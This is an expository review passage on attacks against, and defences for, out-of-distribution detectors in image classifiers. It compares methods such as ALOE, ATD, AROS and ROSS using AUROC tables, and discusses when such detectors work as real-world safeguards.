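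The corrected results still greatly weaken the original claim. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the bug and thank Fort in a 2025 version of their paper, where they report about 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100. Fort's own attack, kept within the budget, left more than 20% on CIFAR-100, which he calls preliminary. The two CIFAR-100 figures may differ because Fort attacked a stronger version that used all 54 layers of a large network, whereas Zhang and colleagues had attacked a demonstration model from a public notebook. Both figures are well below the 48% originally claimed, so most of the apparent robustness on CIFAR-100 disappeared under attacks designed for this defence. The ensemble and relative-distance results from 2022 were tested with a simpler attack than AutoAttack, so they could shrink in the same way.

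Fort also disputes what should count as a successful attack. At a lecture in November 2024, Fort asked the audience to classify two altered images from a short list of classes. The model had taken a house for a road and a sea for a mountain, and most people agreed with it. Fort argues that if an alteration changes what a person sees, the model's new answer is not clearly a mistake. This is a fair objection to counting every changed answer as a failure, but two selected images cannot show how often it applies. It has little force against the 2022 results, where the allowed alteration was an eighth as large and the crab and airplane were still recognizable.

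## Later tests and the use of OOD detection as a safeguard

Later attacks confirmed and extended Fort's result. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Mohammad Azizmalayeri and colleagues used projected gradient descent to attack detectors' scores directly, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. They tested both ordinary detectors and several defences. The table gives the AUROC of their ViT with CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, averaged over eight OOD datasets ranging from handwritten digits to photographs of birds.

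| ViT score | No attack | Familiar images altered | OOD images altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 87.9% | 26.9% | 12.9% | 0.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 95.1% | 5.3% | 27.9% | 0.0% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 91.5% | 36.5% | 36.1% | 3.7% |

When the attack altered both the familiar and the OOD images, the ViT ranked almost every pair of images in the wrong order. The relative distance again did best under attack, but it was still worse than guessing. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, it scored lower than the plain distance when only the OOD images were altered (44.6% against 49.5%). The relative distance is therefore not a dependable fix at this budget, which is eight times Fort's.

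False alarms, which Fort did not measure, are also easy to cause at 8/255, above all with the plain distance.

### Training on altered images

The usual remedy is adversarial training. For each training image, the developer computes the most harmful change within the budget, then adjusts the network to give the right answer on the altered image. If the developer uses only familiar images, the network gets no practice with anything else. Chen and colleagues therefore added outliers, images from another collection that stand in for the unknown. Their method, ALOE, minimises

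$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(x'+\delta),\, u\big)\Big]$$

Here $L$ is the classification loss, $\delta$ is the pixel change, $\varepsilon$ is the budget and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the outliers. The label $y$ is the correct class of a familiar image. The target $u$ gives every class the same probability, so training pushes the network towards uniform predictions on outliers, including altered ones.

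Protecting a detector against altered outliers does not protect it against altered familiar images, or vice versa. ATOM, a related method, alters only the outliers during training. In CIFAR-100 tests by Azizmalayeri and colleagues, it kept an AUROC of 72.8% against altered OOD images but only 8.9% against altered familiar ones. ALOE trains against both kinds of attack, yet it reached at most 26.4% when the attack altered both groups. Azizmalayeri and colleagues' own method, ATD, trains a separate network to tell embeddings of familiar images from those of outliers, and a generator supplies further artificial outliers. ATD kept 55.3% when the attack altered both groups, the only CIFAR-100 result above 50% in that test.

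ATD did much worse when another group tested it on a harder task. In *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, Mirzaei and Mathis (2024) measured 12.1% for ATD under attack on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, and 57.5% without an attack. They attribute such gaps to stronger attacks and harder test data. The average originally reported for ATD included handwritten digits, which are easy to tell from photographs.

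Adversarial training also tends to lower performance on unaltered images. In *HALO*, Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025) use separate terms in the training loss for ordinary performance and robustness, so a developer can choose the balance between them. They report an average AUROC 3.15 points above the next best method without an attack and 5.44 points above it when both groups of images are altered.

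Reports of robustness can be misleading when the attacks do not target the detector. The original evaluation of the defence OSAD, for example, attacked only the classifier. Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that OSAD's detection AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 81.3% under that kind of attack but 54.4% when the attack targeted the detection score.

The same problem probably affects *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2025). With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, its defence had an AUROC of 87.26% on clean images and 88.13% under projected gradient descent. An attack that targeted the detector's score should have lowered the AUROC, so the result is little evidence of robustness to such an attack.

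An attack on the classifier can also make a detector fail. Lorenz and colleagues tested whether 16 detectors flagged images altered to fool the classifier. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 and a budget of 4/255, at least six detectors had an AUROC below 1%. One likely reason is that the attack makes the classifier very confident in its wrong label, and many detectors treat confidence as a sign that an image is familiar. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that such detectors are not ready for real-world use.

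Li, Chang and Chen define success the opposite way. They consider an altered photograph of a familiar class still familiar, so they count flagging it as a false alarm. Both definitions make practical sense, because a flag on an altered stop sign is useful if the classifier has misclassified the sign and a nuisance otherwise.

### AROS and ROSS

Mirzaei and Mathis's method, AROS, may have the highest published AUROC under attack on Fort's pair of datasets. It passes the embedding $z$ through an extra layer, which moves it over time according to the differential equation $dz/dt = h(z)$. Training shapes $h$ so that familiar and OOD embeddings settle at different resting points, and a small displacement near a resting point shrinks toward zero. In the simplest case, $dz/dt = -2(z - z^*)$, the distance to the resting point $z^*$ after time $t$ is $e^{-2t}$ times its initial value, so about 14%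 of a displacement is left after one unit of time.

AROS needs no outlier images because it fits a Gaussian to the embeddings of each class and draws artificial OOD embeddings from the Gaussian's low-probability outer regions. Mirzaei and Mathis attacked every test image, both in-distribution and OOD, with 1,000 steps of projected gradient descent from ten random starting points, limiting perturbations to 8/255. The table shows some of their AUROC results on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10.

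| Method | Clean | Gaussian noise | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CATEX (built on CLIP) | 85.1% | 57.4% | 4.0% |
| VOS | 71.3% | 53.8% | 5.4% |
| ATOM | 87.5% | 55.3% | 2.0% |
| ATD | 57.5% | 56.0% | 12.1% |
| RODEO | 61.5% | 54.9% | 29.0% |
| AROS | 74.3% | 71.8% | 67.0% |

The margin over RODEO, the next best method, is 38 points. AutoAttack lowered AROS's score only slightly further, to 66.5%, and an adaptive version lowered it to 65.2%. But its 74.3% on clean images is modest, roughly what the plain Mahalanobis distance achieved without large-scale pretraining. With a threshold that classifies 95% of one group correctly, AROS misclassifies 54.2% of the other group without an attack and 67.8% under attack.

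The theory behind AROS covers only small displacements of the embedding and does not limit how far a pixel change can move it. To limit this movement, AROS relies on adversarial training of the network that produces the embeddings. When Mirzaei and Mathis left this training out, the AUROC under attack fell from 67.0% to 41.8%. Without the loss terms that create the stable points, it fell to 12.7%.

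Earlier designs of this kind also seemed more robust than they were. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, built image classifiers with provably stable neural ODE layers. One version, trained only on unaltered images, correctly classified 62.35% of CIFAR-10 images under a projected gradient descent attack. They traced much of this accuracy to the numerical solver, whose varying step size gave the attack misleading gradients. Attacks that relied less on exact gradients still worked.

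That is a reason to test AROS carefully, though it is not evidence that AROS has the same flaw. One of AutoAttack's four components uses no gradients, and AROS withstood the suite. But Fort and Lakshminarayanan's classifier defence also did well against AutoAttack, before attacks designed for that defence removed most of the gain. No independent group appears to have re-tested AROS, so its 67.0% figure still comes only from its developers' own attacks.

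ROSS, the method of Stoica and colleagues, needs no retraining. It adds different random noise to each of 25 copies of an image and takes the median of their scores. It then adjusts the median according to how much the scores vary, because they tend to vary less for familiar images. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and OOD images altered by up to 8/255, ROSS raised the AUROC of GEN, a detector based on the classifier's probabilities, from 5.87% to 43.94%.

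This large change still leaves the detector worse than guessing. With a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, 89% of the altered OOD images pass, compared with 95% for a detector that assigns scores at random. A detector can also approach an AUROC of 50% under attack by responding less to the image. On CIFAR-10, increasing ROSS's noise from 0.1 to 0.25 lowered the clean AUROC from 84.72% to 58.84%. The strongest attack then lowered it only to 50.46%, but the detector was already of little use without an attack.

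The attacks in the main ROSS tests followed the gradient of the original GEN score instead of the final ROSS score. In an appendix, Stoica and colleagues report that one adaptive attack was about 3 points weaker than the standard one. They ran it only on CIFAR-10, with five noisy copies and half the largest budget, so it does not test the 43.94% result. Adaptive attacks can also be stronger than standard ones. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) tested a detector of defects in manufactured products against an attack that took every part of the defence into account. On most measures, AUROC was 5 to 10 points lower than under ordinary projected gradient descent, and it remained between 55.4% and 67.1% on three datasets.

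The AROS and ROSS figures are not directly comparable with Fort's, so they do not show whether AROS or Fort's ViT is harder to fool. They come from attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 in images 32 pixels wide. Fort's main test allowed only 1/255, but on images 384 pixels wide, which have 144 times as many values. If every value changes by the maximum, the Euclidean size of the total change is about 1.7 for the small image and 2.6 for the large one. Fort's attacker could therefore make a larger total change, even though each value could move only an eighth as far. Image size alone also made a large difference in Fort's tests.

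### Accidents and adversaries

Fort gives health care as an example of a high-stakes use of neural networks and cites work by Abhijit Guha Roy and colleagues on skin conditions absent from a dermatology classifier's training data. If an OOD detector flags a photograph of a rare disease, a dermatologist can examine it before anyone acts on a wrong diagnosis.

Fort expects such uses to need stronger protection, but he does not argue that detectors are useless as safeguards. His experiments would not support that claim, because they concern white-box attacks. A rare disease poses a different problem, since nobody has searched for the pixel changes that would make it look familiar.

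An attack finds the allowed change to an image that most misleads the detector, whereas accidental changes arise without regard to the detector. The effects of random noise as small as Fort's changes would mostly cancel out in the score. The AUROC on unaltered images is therefore more relevant to accidental novelty, provided that the test images resemble the images the system will receive. A detector that catches most unfamiliar rashes can prevent many errors even if an expert attacker could defeat it. But a clinic that comes to trust the detector may drop other checks, and the cases it misses would then get less attention than before.

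The attack results matter much more when someone gains from a wrong decision. A patient usually has no reason to hide an unusual rash from a doctor, but a person uploading a forbidden picture wants to get it past the filter. Lyons Keenan and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should slow down when its detector flags fog. An attacker could keep the car from slowing down by altering the camera feed so that the detector scores the fog as familiar. An attacker with full control of the feed could also replace it with a picture of a clear road, so small changes matter most when people are watching the same images or when the attacker controls only part of the input.

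Many attackers also lack access to the model. They can instead compute the changes on another model and hope that they transfer. Azizmalayeri and colleagues tried this against ATD with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, using single-step attacks computed on seven other models. With both groups altered, ATD scored at least 86.5%, compared with 69.3% under direct attack and 94.3% with no attack. Stoica and colleagues found that attacks without access to the model's internals could not reliably degrade ROSS at budgets up to 8/255.

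These results are encouraging, but both detectors already had defences, so the results don't show how well Fort's undefended ViT would resist a transferred attack. That ViT's pretrained weights are public, so an attacker could fine-tune a similar model and use it to compute the changes to an image. Keeping a detector secret makes an attack harder, but how much harder is still unknown for the strongest detectors.

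### Failures without an attacker

Ordinary noise is a more serious objection to using detectors to guard against accidents. In Mirzaei and Mathis's tests, adding Gaussian noise to both familiar and OOD images lowered CATEX's score from 85.1% to 57.4% and ATOM's from 87.5% to 55.3%. Across 15 corruptions, including blur, snow, fog, contrast changes and image compression, CATEX averaged 61.0% and AROS 67.9%. Poor lighting or a cheap sensor can produce similar changes without an attacker.

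These corruptions are much larger than Fort's perturbations. The tests also did not include the Mahalanobis distance on a large fine-tuned ViT, the detector with the record score. They still show that a high AUROC on clean photographs does not guarantee a high one on imperfect photographs, so a user would need to repeat the test on images from the cameras in use.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes the more basic criticism that a distant embedding or an unsure classifier is not the same as a new class. A network is trained only to separate its training classes, so it may not learn the features that separate them from everything else. When Li, Lu and colleagues trained a small network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, because the dogs' embeddings overlapped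 with the cats'.

Li, Lu and colleagues also estimated how much a better score could improve detection. For each network, they trained a linear classifier on embeddings from both groups, which a real detector would not have. On a difficult ImageNet test, the classifier fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC even with embeddings from DINOv2, a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data. They call this error irreducible, which is too strong because a linear classifier can miss differences that a curved boundary would find. The result does suggest that the embeddings lack some of the information needed to separate the groups.

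In a second experiment, using the OOD images to select the most useful directions in the embedding space raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But directions chosen for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others. The relative Mahalanobis distance is meant to remove unhelpful directions using familiar data alone, so it cannot identify which directions will help detect a future OOD image.

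MSP has a different weakness in that it can mistake an ambiguous familiar image for an OOD one. A photograph of several known objects has no single right label, so its highest probability may be low even though it contains nothing new. When Li, Lu and colleagues used only such photographs as the familiar group, AUROC fell to about 60%. Detectors based on the classifier's output also commonly make the opposite error. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, they accepted more than 60% of OOD images on average across 14 networks.

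Showing a network outliers during training helps mainly when they resemble the outliers it is later tested on. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines and to put cups and skyscrapers in an extra "other" class. It then recognised bottles and cans as outliers but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

A defender of OOD detection can argue that a score is useful if it is higher for most new images than for familiar ones, even if it does not measure novelty itself. Fort's ViT met that standard on a difficult pair of datasets, and Li, Lu and colleagues accept that extensive pretraining over many classes generally improves detection. But the ViT's pretraining data almost certainly included the supposedly new classes, and a hospital cannot assume that a model's pretraining data included a rare disease.
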